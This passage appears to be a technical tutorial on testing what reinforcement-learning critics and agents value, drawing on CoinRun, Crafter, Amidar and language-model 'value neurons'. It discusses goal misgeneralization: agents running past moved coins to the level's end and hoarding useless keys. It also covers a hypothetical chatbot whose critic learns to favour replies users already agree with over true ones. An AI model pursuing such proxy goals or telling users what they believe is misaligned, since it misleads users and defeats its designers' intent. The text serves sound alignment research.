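Whether the value is positive or negative is a poor guide to mood. Suppose a designer adds a potential of −10 to every state in which the agent is alive and 0 to the end of the episode. This raises the value of every living state by 10 and leaves all the advantages unchanged, by the shaping result of Ng and colleagues. The map would no longer contain any "depressed" states, but an agent that learned equally well would still walk into the lava.

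The team also trained a second agent with a penalty of −2 for any death, including death by lava. That agent stopped ending its episodes in lava and did considerably better at collecting diamonds and eating plants. In the example above, the agent would now lose 2 at once by entering lava. Dying of thirst would lose it 1.37 in total, made up of 0.56 for the lost health and 0.81 for the death penalty discounted over 90 steps, so staying alive is better even if help never comes. The change in behavior shows that the lava deaths depended on the penalty for dying. It is less certain how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because the second agent also started from seed 50 and its learning rate shrank over a shorter run. Matthews and colleagues saw reward climb faster near the end of their training runs and attributed this to the learning-rate schedule.

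The lack of a penalty for falling into lava appears to be a quirk of the faster version, Craftax-Classic. In the original game, Crafter, as Hafner describes it, the player dies in lava because its health reaches zero, and the loss of health carries the usual penalty. The penalty for a fall at full health would be 0.9, which is worse than the 0.56 for dying slowly. Matthews and colleagues do not include lava in their list of differences between Craftax-Classic and Crafter. The documentation of EnvPool, a library that runs many game environments at high speed, lists lava and death as separate ways for a Craftax-Classic episode to end. An engineer who knew only Hafner's description would have had no reason to expect an agent to prefer lava to thirst.

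### Attribution: dividing the output among things on the screen

When an agent sees pixels, it is harder to know which feature to edit. Attribution methods help by dividing the critic's output among the features the network has detected. The "good news" and "bad news" labels for objects in CoinRun came from one such method, integrated gradients.

They split the network at a hidden layer. Let $A$ be the layer's activations for one screen, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, which turns them into a value. Each activation's share of the value is then

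$$A \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The formula scales the activations up from zero to their actual level and adds up how sensitive the value is to each of them along the way. The shares sum to $F(A) - F(0)$, the difference between the value of this screen and the value the network would give if the layer were silent.

Summing the gradients along the path matters because a network can saturate. Suppose the value rises by 1 as a coin detector's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stops rising. At an activation of 2, a tiny change has no effect, so a method that used only the gradient there would give the coin a share of 0, while integrated gradients give it the full 1.

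A second method then groups the shares into a few features, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, and the interface colors the parts of the screen where each one matters. The sign of a share shows whether the feature raises or lowers the critic's value.

The map is most useful for finding mistakes. The team searched for steps where events turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. This search turned up the background shape that the network mistook for a coin. It also turned up the reverse case, where the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw and the value dropped from 94% to 85% for one step. A plot of the value alone would have shown both changes without explaining them.

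An object's share of the value can have a surprising sign, as the CoinRun researchers explain with an example. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or it could add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, and the total would be the same on every ordinary level. In the second case, the map would show the wall as lowering the value, although seeing it is a good sign. Removing the coin and keeping the wall would distinguish the two cases, and researchers have run a test of that kind on a different CoinRun agent.

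The critic may also rely on things that don't affect the game. When the team trained a network on only 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as though it had memorized how many steps were left, and the features corresponded to irrelevant background objects. The network finished almost every level it had trained on, but only 62% to 64% of new ones.

#### Editing the network instead of the screen

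To check their map, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received the signal for one feature. They then counted how often the agent failed, over 10,000 levels for each version:

| Network | Killed by a buzzsaw | Killed by an enemy moving left | Killed by an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
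| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw deaths about 34 times as common and left the other failures almost unchanged. This is much stronger evidence than a colored map, because removing a mislabeled feature would not have caused such a specific failure. The smaller rise in deaths from enemies moving right may come from enemies that change direction.

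The network also had ways to detect buzzsaws without this feature. When the team made buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them, more than the edited network did, so the edited network was still avoiding many.

In this network, the value and the action probabilities come from the same final layers, so the edit changed the actor's input as well as the critic's. The failures show that the agent uses the feature to avoid buzzsaws, but they don't show that the critic's output had any part in it.

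### Most claims based on saliency maps go untested

Attribution belongs to a wider family of saliency maps, which includes the ones Wang and colleagues drew for Enduro. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers on game-playing agents. Of the 46 claims, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only 3 came with further experiments. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver in Seaquest but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues question whether any observation could show this to be false.

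They suggest writing such claims so that an edit can test them, by stating which object the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behavior should result. They then edited the game's state, using a version of the Atari games that allows this, and let the game redraw the screen.

Their best example is the tunnel in Breakout. A saliency map of an agent they trained is bright around the gap in the bricks, but the brightness depends heavily on where the tunnel is on the screen. If the map were bright because the agent aims at tunnels, as is popularly believed, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight grew weaker on the left and stronger on the right, and it did not return to its old pattern even after they moved the ball and paddle to match.

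They ran two more tests in Amidar, a maze game in which the player fills in line segments while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player. The researchers changed the score in four ways, for instance by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. Its brightness hardly changed, but the agent collected less reward, usually because it died early. The size of the drop depended on the change. The map correctly showed that the network used the score, but not how much a wrong score would reduce the reward.

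The researchers measured the brightness of enemies over 1,000 frames and found no consistent relationship with distance from the player, although nearby enemies had seemed brighter. Moving the enemies closer or farther away also had almost no effect on their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues also sort edits by what they change. Blurring a patch of pixels changes the image but not the game, so it can produce a screen unlike any the network has seen. Reflecting a scene changes the positions of things but keeps their meaning. A "fat-hand" edit changes more than the experimenter intended. Replacing diamonds with stone in Crafter comes close to this, because it also creates a block that the agent can mine.

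### Playing on from the edited state

The Crafter tests compare the critic with the rules of the game, which is enough to check which of two values should be higher, but not how large each should be. Checking that requires letting the agent play on from the edited state and measuring the reward it collects. Suppose someone moves the cheese in room A of the five-room gridworld to the opposite corner. If the critic still gives the room a value of 10, but the agent walks to the old spot and finds the cheese on only 3 runs out of 10, the true value is now 3 and the critic overestimates it by 7.

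Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made this comparison in Amidar. They call the gap the value estimate error, written here with $\hat{V}$ for the critic's output:

$$\text{VEE}_\pi(s) = \hat{V}(s) - V^\pi(s)$$

Their agent used the dueling network described earlier. They built a copy of the game in which they could remove enemies, move one along its path, add or fill in line segments, and change where the player starts. The real game always starts the same way, so none of these starting positions could have come up during training.

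From the normal start, the critic's errors were small and fell about equally on both sides of zero. From the edited starts, the critic always overestimated. It also overestimated in positions that the agent could have reached in the normal game but usually didn't, such as those taken from human play. The larger the overestimate, the less reward the agent collected.

In one example, filling in a single line segment cut the agent's reward to about a tenth. Each segment gives a reward only once, so the edit should have lowered the value slightly, much as an extra tool does in Crafter. The edit also left the agent closer to finishing the level. In the worst cases, with filled segments or a new starting point, the agent mostly stood still and sometimes died without completing a single segment.

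To find out whether the edited games were harder, Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each of them. Agents trained with filled segments collected 77% as much reward as the original agent did in the normal game, and agents trained with random starting points collected 90%. Good play was therefore possible in both cases, and the original agent's losses there were mostly due to its lack of competence. Agents trained with enemies removed collected only 14%. Training with 50 random actions at the start of each episode, which exposed the agent to more varied positions, nearly doubled its reward in the edited games.

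Given these results, a high value on an edited screen is ambiguous. The agent may have good prospects there, or the critic may be responding to a screen unlike any it has seen. In Crafter, an experimenter could check by actually giving a beginner the late-game inventory and recording the return. If the argument about unrewarded achievements is right, the agent would often collect more reward than the critic predicted.

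Even an accurate critic does not settle what an agent prefers. Suppose one agent pursues red objects, another pursues reward, and their critics are identical. Painting the red goal blue would change both critics' outputs by the same amount. Only the agents' behavior could differ, as the first might ignore the blue goal while the second walks straight to it.

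## Finding out whether the critic's number affects the agent's choices

Letting the agent play on from an edited state shows whether the critic's forecast is accurate, but the code that turns the networks' outputs into actions determines whether the agent uses that forecast. Some agents choose every move by comparing critic outputs, while others run the critic only during training.

To test whether the critic's number affects the agent's choices, an engineer can replace the critic's output with a different number during play, keep everything else the same, including the random seeds, and compare the agent's actions with and without the replacement. If no action ever changes, the critic values shown as colors on a value map can't be driving the agent's choices.

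### How three designs use their critics

DQN, the Atari agent, has no actor. In each state it takes the action with the highest Q, so the critic's values determine every move, but only through how they compare within that state. If the two best actions have values of 17 and 16.5, the agent takes the first, just as it would if they were 3 and 2.5. A value map would color the first state much darker, although the agent makes the same choice in both. An agent that picks actions at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^Q$, would also behave the same in both states, choosing the better of these two actions over the other 62% of the time.

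The values of two states affect the agent's choice between them only when it can reach both from where it is. The reward for each move also matters. Suppose one move gives no reward and leads to a state worth 17, while another gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 16.5. With a discount of 0.99, the first move has a Q of 16.83 and the second a Q of 17.34, so the agent goes to the state with the lower value.

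A PPO agent samples its actions from the actor's probabilities and uses the critic only in training, to estimate advantages. The estimate starts from the difference between what the critic predicted and what happened one step later:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the rewards that followed rather than on the critic. If the critic's output for the next state is too high by 1, $\delta_t$ rises by $\gamma$ and the next term in the sum falls by $\gamma\lambda$, so the advantage rises by $\gamma(1-\lambda)$. With a discount of 0.999 and $\lambda = 0.95$, common settings for CoinRun, that is about 0.05. The actor therefore learns mostly from rewards the agent received, and a single mistake by the critic has little effect.

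Deleting a PPO agent's critic after training doesn't change the agent's actions. However, the actor and critic often share their early layers, so training the critic can affect which features of the screen the actor has available.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses its critic on every move. It simulates many lines of play from the current position, and when a line reaches a new position, the critic scores it. The program averages these scores for each possible move and decides which move to explore next by the highest value of

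$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average score found through move $a$, $P$ is the actor's probability for the move, $N(s)$ is the number of lines simulated so far, $N(s,a)$ is the number that began with $a$, and $c$ is a constant. In competition, the program then plays the move it has explored most.

Suppose move X has an average score of 0.6 and move Y has 0.4, but the actor gives X a probability of 10% and Y 90%. With $c = 1.25$, a search of 50 lines explores Y about 31 times and X about 19 times, so the program plays Y. A search of 800 lines explores X about 646 times, and the program plays X. The longer the search, the more the critic's scores outweigh the actor's probabilities. When a line reaches the end of the game, the program uses the real result instead of the critic's score, so a search that reached every ending would not need the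 critic.

| Design | How the agent picks an action | What changing the critic's output during play does |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Takes the action with the highest Q | Changes the action if a different one now ranks first in that state |
| PPO | Samples from the actor's probabilities | Nothing |
| AlphaZero-style search | Plays the move it explored most | Can change the move, especially in a long search |

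The networks alone don't determine which row of the table an agent belongs to. An engineer can take an actor and critic from ordinary training and add a step that uses the critic to score possible next states, as *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* did. The critic then starts to affect behavior, so the engineer has to read the code that runs during play as well as the training code.

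### An agent that walks past its critic's highest value

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) showed that a PPO agent's choices can contradict its critic. The agent trained on Procgen's version of CoinRun, with the coin always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. The team wanted to know whether the critic's value depended on the coin, the end of the level or both.

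The critic evaluated 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its average output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

This critic could forecast reward well on the training levels, because the wall predicted the reward as reliably as the coin did. The forecast fails when the coin is elsewhere. An agent that has missed the coin and is standing at the end of the level will usually collect nothing more, yet the critic's output is highest there. A value map would wrongly suggest that the agent likes walls.

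Langosco and colleagues also drew attribution maps, using the gradient of the critic's output with respect to each pixel. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The gradients' signs were hard to interpret because a buzzsaw sometimes appeared to raise the value, so the team looked only at the strength of each highlight. They acknowledge that, judging by the maps alone, the coin might still matter somewhat. The comparison of 950 images is better evidence because it measures the critic's output directly, although an average could hide effects that cancel out between images.

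To find out whether the actor followed the critic, the team built levels where the agent could walk through the end wall. An agent that sought the states its critic valued most would stop at the wall, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right. In the episode the paper plots, the critic's output peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall.

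The same critic would have produced different behavior in a planning agent. If the critic outputs 9 beside the wall and 6 beyond it, a planning agent that compares next states would score waiting at 0.999 × 9 = 8.99 and moving right at 0.999 × 6 = 5.99, so it would stay at the wall. The PPO agent doesn't make this comparison, so the critic's higher value beside the wall doesn't keep it there.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic learned to value being at the wall, while the actor learned to move right. Both habits work on every training level, so training did not force the two to agree on other levels. The difference may come from their tasks. The critic has to predict when the reward will arrive, and a wall in view is a good sign that it is close. The actor has to choose a button, and "right" is usually the correct one. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*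 (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the project on the forum LessWrong, suggests that training favored moving right because it is a simple rule for choosing actions.

The agent had never met a wall it could walk through, so this experiment doesn't show how often the actor and critic disagree in ordinary levels. The team fitted the description "move right" to the agent's behavior, and they accept that other descriptions are possible. But the result rules out the idea that this agent heads for whatever its critic values most. Langosco and colleagues add that a mismatch between actor and critic could lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function.

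#### Hilton's comments on the interpretability work

The 2021 post had tried to answer the same question by examining a network's internal features. jbkjr and Langosco took the tools from *Understanding RL Vision*, where the coin had appeared to raise the critic's value, and applied them to levels with the coin in random places. In these levels, the coin generally no longer appeared to raise the value. The original analysis had found one feature that clearly detected coins, but now several features included coins, some together with buzzsaws or colored ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive. They also plotted the critic's output over one episode and found it plausible that the output rose slightly for the coin, but it rose far more as the agent approached the right-hand wall.

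Jacob Hilton, the first author of "Understanding RL Vision", replied in the comments. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but he raised four points about the interpretability work:

- The network had learned on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks some gray squares in the top left of the screen. The test images were therefore even less familiar to the network than the team may have realized.
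- The team used the altered levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure each feature's share of the value. A coin feature might still have contributed a little but have been too weak for the method to select. Choosing the features on ordinary levels and measuring them on altered ones would check this.
- If the coin feature did contribute less, either the early layers detected the coin less strongly or the later layers gave it less weight. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both.
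- The example images shown for each feature are the ones that activate it most. A feature that gives coins only a small weight can therefore have coins in most of its examples. One feature in his own article has buzzsaws in all its examples but often responds to platforms without any.

Hilton's third point matters for any claim that a critic "ignores" an object. A network that fails to recognize a coin in an unusual place has the same output as one that recognizes it but gives it no weight. The 2022 experiment compares the critic's outputs without dividing them up, so it avoids the problem of selecting features, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations either.

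### When a planning agent's critic looks like its values

The best case for reading value as preference comes from agents that use their critics' values to choose actions. For example, a planning agent stands in a corridor with one door to room A, which its critic scores at 10, and one to room D, scored at 3.6. The agent compares the two numbers and enters A. If an engineer changes D's number to 12, the agent enters D. The critic's output causes the choice, and anyone who had read the values as preferences would have predicted it correctly.

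The introductory post *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* builds on this idea with a hypothetical chatbot that has three parts. The actor proposes a reply, a model predicts how the user will respond, and the critic reads the model's internal activity and scores the reply. If the score is high, the chatbot sends the reply, and otherwise the actor looks for a better one. According to the post, the critic in such a system determines the AI's goals, which is an advantage for safety because engineers would know which component holds them.

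The post then considers what the critic would learn if human ratings provided the reward. The critic could learn to value honesty by comparing each reply with what the model represents as true, or it could compare the reply with what the model predicts the user believes. The two comparisons are about equally complex, but the second predicts ratings better, because users sometimes give low ratings to true statements that they think are false. The chatbot would therefore choose replies that users already agree with. The post also warns more generally that a critic may learn a messy collection of patterns that happen to predict reward. This describes the CoinRun critic and its wall fairly well.

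People who hold this view often extend it to the human brain. The post describes several critic-like predictors in the brain, called thought assessors, and says that the one for valence, roughly how good or bad a thought seems, is especially important in determining what people want. It credits Steve Byrnes with great recent progress on a theory of human preferences. On a stronger version of this view, a person's values are close to value in the reinforcement learning sense, which is an estimate of future reward, and people attach these estimates even to ideas as abstract as freedom.

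A common objection to the critic view uses the example of heroin. The drug would strongly activate a person's reward system, but someone who avoids heroin does not prefer it. On this account, the avoidance is a habit that the person's actor learned over a lifetime, so examining only the reward circuitry would give the wrong picture of the person's values. Defenders of the critic view reply that the critic trained those habits, and that a person who thinks the decision through also imagines withdrawal and poverty, which the critic scores very low.

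Part of this disagreement comes from mixing up reward and value. Suppose the drug gives a reward of 10 at once and then −1 on each of the next 100 steps. With a discount of 0.99, its value is 10 − 62.8 = −52.8, so an accurate critic would score it very low. The objection is stronger when the critic has never learned about the later steps, or when a person acts from habit without consulting the critic. A PPO agent is always in the second situation while it plays.

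A planning agent's choice depends on its critic, on which options its actor or search proposes, and on where its model predicts each option leads. If the model wrongly predicts that the door to room D opens into room A, the agent may walk into D even though its critic is accurate. In the heroin example, whether the person thinks of withdrawal may matter more than how low the critic scores it.

You can therefore tell from a planning agent's critic which of the situations it compares the agent prefers, but the preference is instrumental. The agent enters A only because it plays D badly, and if it learned D's two turns it would have no reason to favor either room. Planning further ahead can also remove the preference. An agent that can simulate both of D's junctions would find the route to the cheese before entering, so a score of 3.6 would underestimate what it can achieve in D.

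The critic's score also doesn't distinguish means from ends. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state environment, the instrumental state has a reward of −1 but nearly the same value as the terminal goal. A planning agent would readily move to that state, and its choice would not show whether it cared about the state itself or only about the state that follows it.

### Value neurons in language models

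The chatbot in the alignment post is hypothetical, and the post notes that current language models have no separate actor, model and critic. Even if developers use a critic while training a language model with reinforcement learning, the finished model normally writes by sampling from its own probabilities for the next piece of text, much as a PPO agent samples its moves. The network could still contain something like a value estimate, and *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports finding one.

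They define the value of a partly written answer as the probability that the model will reach a correct final answer if it continues from there. In the notation for state value, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy is the model itself.

The team trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the model's internal activations at one layer and predicts this value. They trained it with temporal-difference learning, as for an ordinary critic. Each of the probe's inputs is one number from the layer's output, which the paper calls a neuron. The team removed these inputs in stages, starting with those the probe gave the smallest weights, and checked whether it could still predict success. It did about as well with less than 1% of them, which the paper calls value neurons.

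Before the model has written anything, the probe is only moderately accurate at predicting whether the answer will be correct. The team measured this by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a random question the model goes on to answer correctly than to one it gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, the AUC averaged 0.67 for the value neurons, 0.62 for question length alone, and 0.52 for the model's stated confidence. For the smallest model, question length predicted better than the value neurons on both sets. The 0.67 also comes from whichever amount of pruning worked best, which favors the method. By the end of the answer, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8.

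A probe shows only that the activations contain information about success. To test whether the model needs these neurons, the team set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero left accuracy at 74.6% on average, and doing so with neurons selected by a probe for predicting the next word left it at 76.4%.

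They also zeroed the value neurons of layer 2 on other tasks:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues take the difference between reasoning and recall as a sign that the neurons may be specifically related to reward. Answer length could also explain the difference. Recalling a fact usually takes a few words, while solving a mathematics problem can take hundreds. If the damage ruined one word in a thousand, a 10-word answer would be intact 99% of the time and a 500-word solution only 61%. The team tested recall only after the edit in layer 2, so it is unclear whether the model could still recall facts after the same edit in layer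 5, which reduced its accuracy in mathematics to 1.2%.

The paper calls this causal evidence preliminary. A probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and some of the selected neurons may matter because their activations are unusually large. Removing four other kinds of unusual neurons or activations in layer 2 did less harm, and the most harmful of these removals lowered accuracy in mathematics to 65.8%. The paper also credits Nell Watson with an independent, pre-registered replication that improved the team's understanding of the results.

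Even a firm causal result would leave open what the neurons do. Zeroing a neuron shows that the network uses the information it carries, as did the edit that removed the buzzsaw feature in CoinRun. A neuron that represents the type of problem, for example, could help the model solve the problem and also help a probe predict success. To show that the model uses an estimate of its own success, researchers would have to raise or lower that estimate without damaging anything else and see whether the model changes its approach. Xu and colleagues suggest steering the neurons as a next step.

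The paper's theoretical motivation doesn't fill this gap. It cites a formula for an idealized policy that trades off reward against variety, where $\tau$ sets how random the choices are:

$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau}$$

The right-hand side is the advantage divided by $\tau$. The advantage stays the same when shaping shifts every action's value in a state by the same amount, so a policy of this kind doesn't need to represent the state value to act. Xu and colleagues present the formula as motivation, not proof.

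A high reading from the probe means that the model is likely to get the answer right. The reading depends on the question's difficulty and the model's skill, so it will usually be high for a simple sum and low for a hard proof. As with rooms A and D, this difference doesn't show a preference. The neurons also seem to predate reward training, since the original Qwen model, before its reinforcement learning, had many of the same value neurons as the later version. The overlap between the two sets (shared neurons as a fraction of all neurons in either) was 0.28, compared with 0.005 for random sets of that size.

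An estimate of success can still affect a language model's output if someone adds a search that uses it. Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict how much each new paragraph raises or lowers the chance of a correct answer. They called the neurons this probe relies on "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward. At each step, they had the model write four candidate continuations and kept the one with the highest predicted gain. Averaged over three models, accuracy in mathematics was 72.3% with this method and 66.1% when the choice among the four was random.

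In that setup the estimate determines which paragraph is chosen, as a critic determines which move a planning agent makes, but only because the researchers wrote code that uses it. The code chooses paragraphs that make a correct answer more likely on the problem the model has been given. Neither probe shows which problem the model would choose if a user offered it an easy one and a hard one.

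## Testing what an agent prefers by giving it choices

To find out whether an agent prefers cheese to crumbs, an engineer can put both within its reach and record which one it takes. Because the agent has equal access to both, its circumstances can't explain why it takes one more often. This choice test relies only on behavior, so it works on any agent, including one that never uses a critic.

### Designing a fair choice

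Suppose an agent learned in a gridworld where the cheese always lay on a red tile. It reaches the cheese every time, but the engineer can't tell from the training levels whether it is heading for cheese or for red tiles. The engineer begins by listing goals that would lead to the same behavior on every training level. A practical way to find them is to write down everything that was always true when the reward arrived, such as the object, its color, its position and what lay next to it.

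The test level then separates the two things the agent might prefer. One corridor ends in cheese on a gray tile, and the other ends in an empty red tile. The corridors have the same length, hazards and number of turns. The engineer also closes each corridor in turn and checks that the agent reaches the end of the other, because if the agent can't get through one corridor, choosing the other doesn't show a preference.

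The two outcomes then swap places. Suppose the agent takes the cheese on 90% of runs when it is on the left and 60% when it is on the right. The agent takes the cheese 75% of the time on average, and the 30-point gap comes from a habit of turning left. A test that always put the cheese on the left would have overstated the agent's preference for it.

When two outcomes are equally easy to reach, the agent's choice shows only which one it prefers. To find out by how much, the engineer lengthens the path to the preferred outcome until the agent switches. Changing the path also helps rule out accidental choices, since an agent may pick up an object only because it lies on the way to something else. If the agent takes a detour to get the object, the object must be affecting its choice. Finally, the engineer removes whatever one of the outcomes leads to and checks whether the agent still pursues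 that outcome.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, show why watching an agent is not enough. They trained two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end and a floor of either grass or sand. Agent A saw only two of the four combinations of floor and pill position, so the floor always indicated where the pill was. Agent B saw all four. They then changed the pill's position or the floor at random.

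| Measurement | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the pill when the floor indicates its position | about 99% | 99.6% |
| Reaches the pill when the team sets its position at random | 47% to 54% | 99.6% |
| Goes to the end indicated by the floor when the team sets the floor at random | about 99% | about 50% |

On the original levels the two agents look the same. The difference appears in a formula from causal analysis, where $T$ is the end the agent goes to, $R$ the pill's position and $F$ the floor:

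$$P(T = \text{left} \mid do(R = \text{left})) = \sum_f P(T = \text{left} \mid F = f, R = \text{left})\,P(F = f)$$

The "do" means that the experimenter put the pill on the left instead of finding it there. If agent A looks only at the floor, it always goes left on one kind of floor and never on the other. Each kind occurs half the time, so the overall probability of A going left is 0.5, close to the measured 0.536. In the original levels, a pill on the left always comes with the floor that sends A left, so A seems to follow the pill.

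### Cheese against crumbs

A choice test can also measure the strength of a preference. Suppose the agent from the five-room gridworld stands at a junction. It can go to the crumbs, worth 5, which it always reaches, or try for the cheese, worth 10, which it reaches with probability $p$. If it fails, the episode ends with no reward. With a discount of 1, trying for the cheese gives an expected return of $10p$, so an agent that maximizes expected return tries for the cheese when $p$ is above 0.5 and goes to the crumbs when it is below.

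Let $w$ stand for the weight that the agent's choices imply for each food. At the switching point $p^*$, the two options are equally good:

$$p^* \, w_{\text{cheese}} = w_{\text{crumbs}}, \qquad \frac{w_{\text{cheese}}}{w_{\text{crumbs}}} = \frac{1}{p^*}$$

If the agent switches at $p = 0.5$, cheese is worth twice as much to it as crumbs, which matches the reward code. If it keeps choosing the cheese until $p$ falls to 0.3, cheese is worth about 3.3 times as much to it.

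The agent can respond to $p$ only if something in its observation shows the risk. The ice from room B would do, since each icy step carries a 0.2 chance of a fatal slip:

| Icy steps before the cheese | $p$ | Choice if cheese is worth 2 times as much | Choice if cheese is worth 3.3 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | cheese | cheese |
| 3 | 0.51 | cheese | cheese |
| 4 | 0.41 | crumbs | cheese |
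| 5 | 0.33 | crumbs | cheese |
| 6 | 0.26 | crumbs | crumbs |

An agent that accepts five icy steps but not six has a switching point between 0.26 and 0.33, so it values cheese about 3.1 to 3.8 times as much as crumbs. The agent may not know how dangerous a long stretch of ice is if its training never included one, so the engineer should choose risks that the agent has met before.

A low switching point could also mean that the agent likes gambling, rather than that it strongly prefers cheese. The engineer can check this by halving both chances, so that the agent reaches the crumbs only half the time. If a fixed ratio of 3.3 explains the agent's choices, it should now switch when its chance of cheese is 0.15. If it switches at a different chance, no single ratio explains its choices.

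The same method works when the agent has to travel farther for one of the options. With a discount of 0.99, an agent that maximizes return values cheese at slightly more than 5 if it is 68 steps farther away than the crumbs, and at slightly less than 5 if it is 69 steps farther.

#### Measuring the probability with the agent itself

The value of $p$ must be the agent's own chance of success, including the effect of its mistakes. In room D of the gridworld, for example, the agent's wrong turns reduce $p$ to 0.36. An agent that maximizes return should choose the crumbs over room D, since the expected return is 5 for the crumbs and only 3.6 for room D. An engineer who assumed that $p$ was 1 would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers crumbs to cheese.

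To measure $p$, the engineer starts the agent at the entrance to room D with no other option and counts how often it reaches the cheese. If it succeeds on 144 of 400 runs, the estimate is 36%, plus or minus about 5 points. The weights and the amount of random play should be the same as in the choice test.

An agent's competence can vary a great deal within a single room. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a pill that was always in the southern part of a room. When they moved the pill, the agent collected it 99% of the time in the south, 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. If an engineer put cheese in the north and crumbs in the south, the cheese would be worth 2.3 to this agent and the crumbs 4.9, so it could take the crumbs every time and still prefer cheese.

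### Taking away what an outcome leads to

A choice shows which outcome an agent takes, but not whether the agent wants that outcome for its own sake. Psychologists who study animal learning address the same problem with a method called outcome devaluation. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. Rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind without pressing. The researchers then made one of the foods unpleasant by pairing it with an injection that made the rats ill. When they returned the lever, it no longer delivered food.

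Rats that had learned to dislike the lever's food pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food. No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learned from new pellets that pressing was no longer worthwhile. The difference shows that they pressed the lever because of the food it used to bring. Adams later found that rats with much more practice at the lever kept pressing even after they had learned to dislike its food, which psychologists call a habit.

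An engineer could try repeating this test on a trained network by changing the cheese reward to 0 in the code. But if the weights are frozen, the agent will behave exactly as before, because the network never receives the reward as an input. The engineer can instead make the loss visible, for example by removing the treasure above the ladder in the treasure-hunting game and seeing whether the agent still climbs.

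Another test is to give the agent extra training in a separate room where cheese gives 0 reward, freeze the weights again, and return the agent to the junction. A second copy of the agent should get the same training with crumbs giving 0 reward instead, because extra training can change behavior in other ways.

If the agent stops pursuing the object once the payoff is gone, its preference was instrumental. Continued pursuit is less informative, because the agent may have a terminal preference, but it may also be acting from habit or failing to detect the change.

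#### Keys that open nothing

Langosco and colleagues ran what amounts to a devaluation test in a maze with keys and chests. The agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavior as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

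This behavior could come from a terminal preference for keys or from a habit of fetching every key, because the agent had never encountered a useless one. Déletang and colleagues deliberately trained agents to differ in this habit, using a room where a key opens the door to a reward. An agent trained only with the door closed always fetched the key, even when the door was open. An agent trained with both open and closed doors fetched it only when the door was closed.

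Another network learned the Procgen game Heist, in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. In a test maze with no locks, where the agent could walk straight to any of the four objects, it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. When the experimenters added the same number to every activation in one layer, it went to the green key first in up to 94% of trials. The activations normally rise as the agent collects keys, so the change probably made the network act as if it were later in the game. Its choice of blue therefore seems to reflect the order of the task more than a liking for blue keys.

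### Coins, cheese and a yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one rewarded in training. Their best-known case is the CoinRun agent described earlier, which generally runs past the coin when it has been moved.

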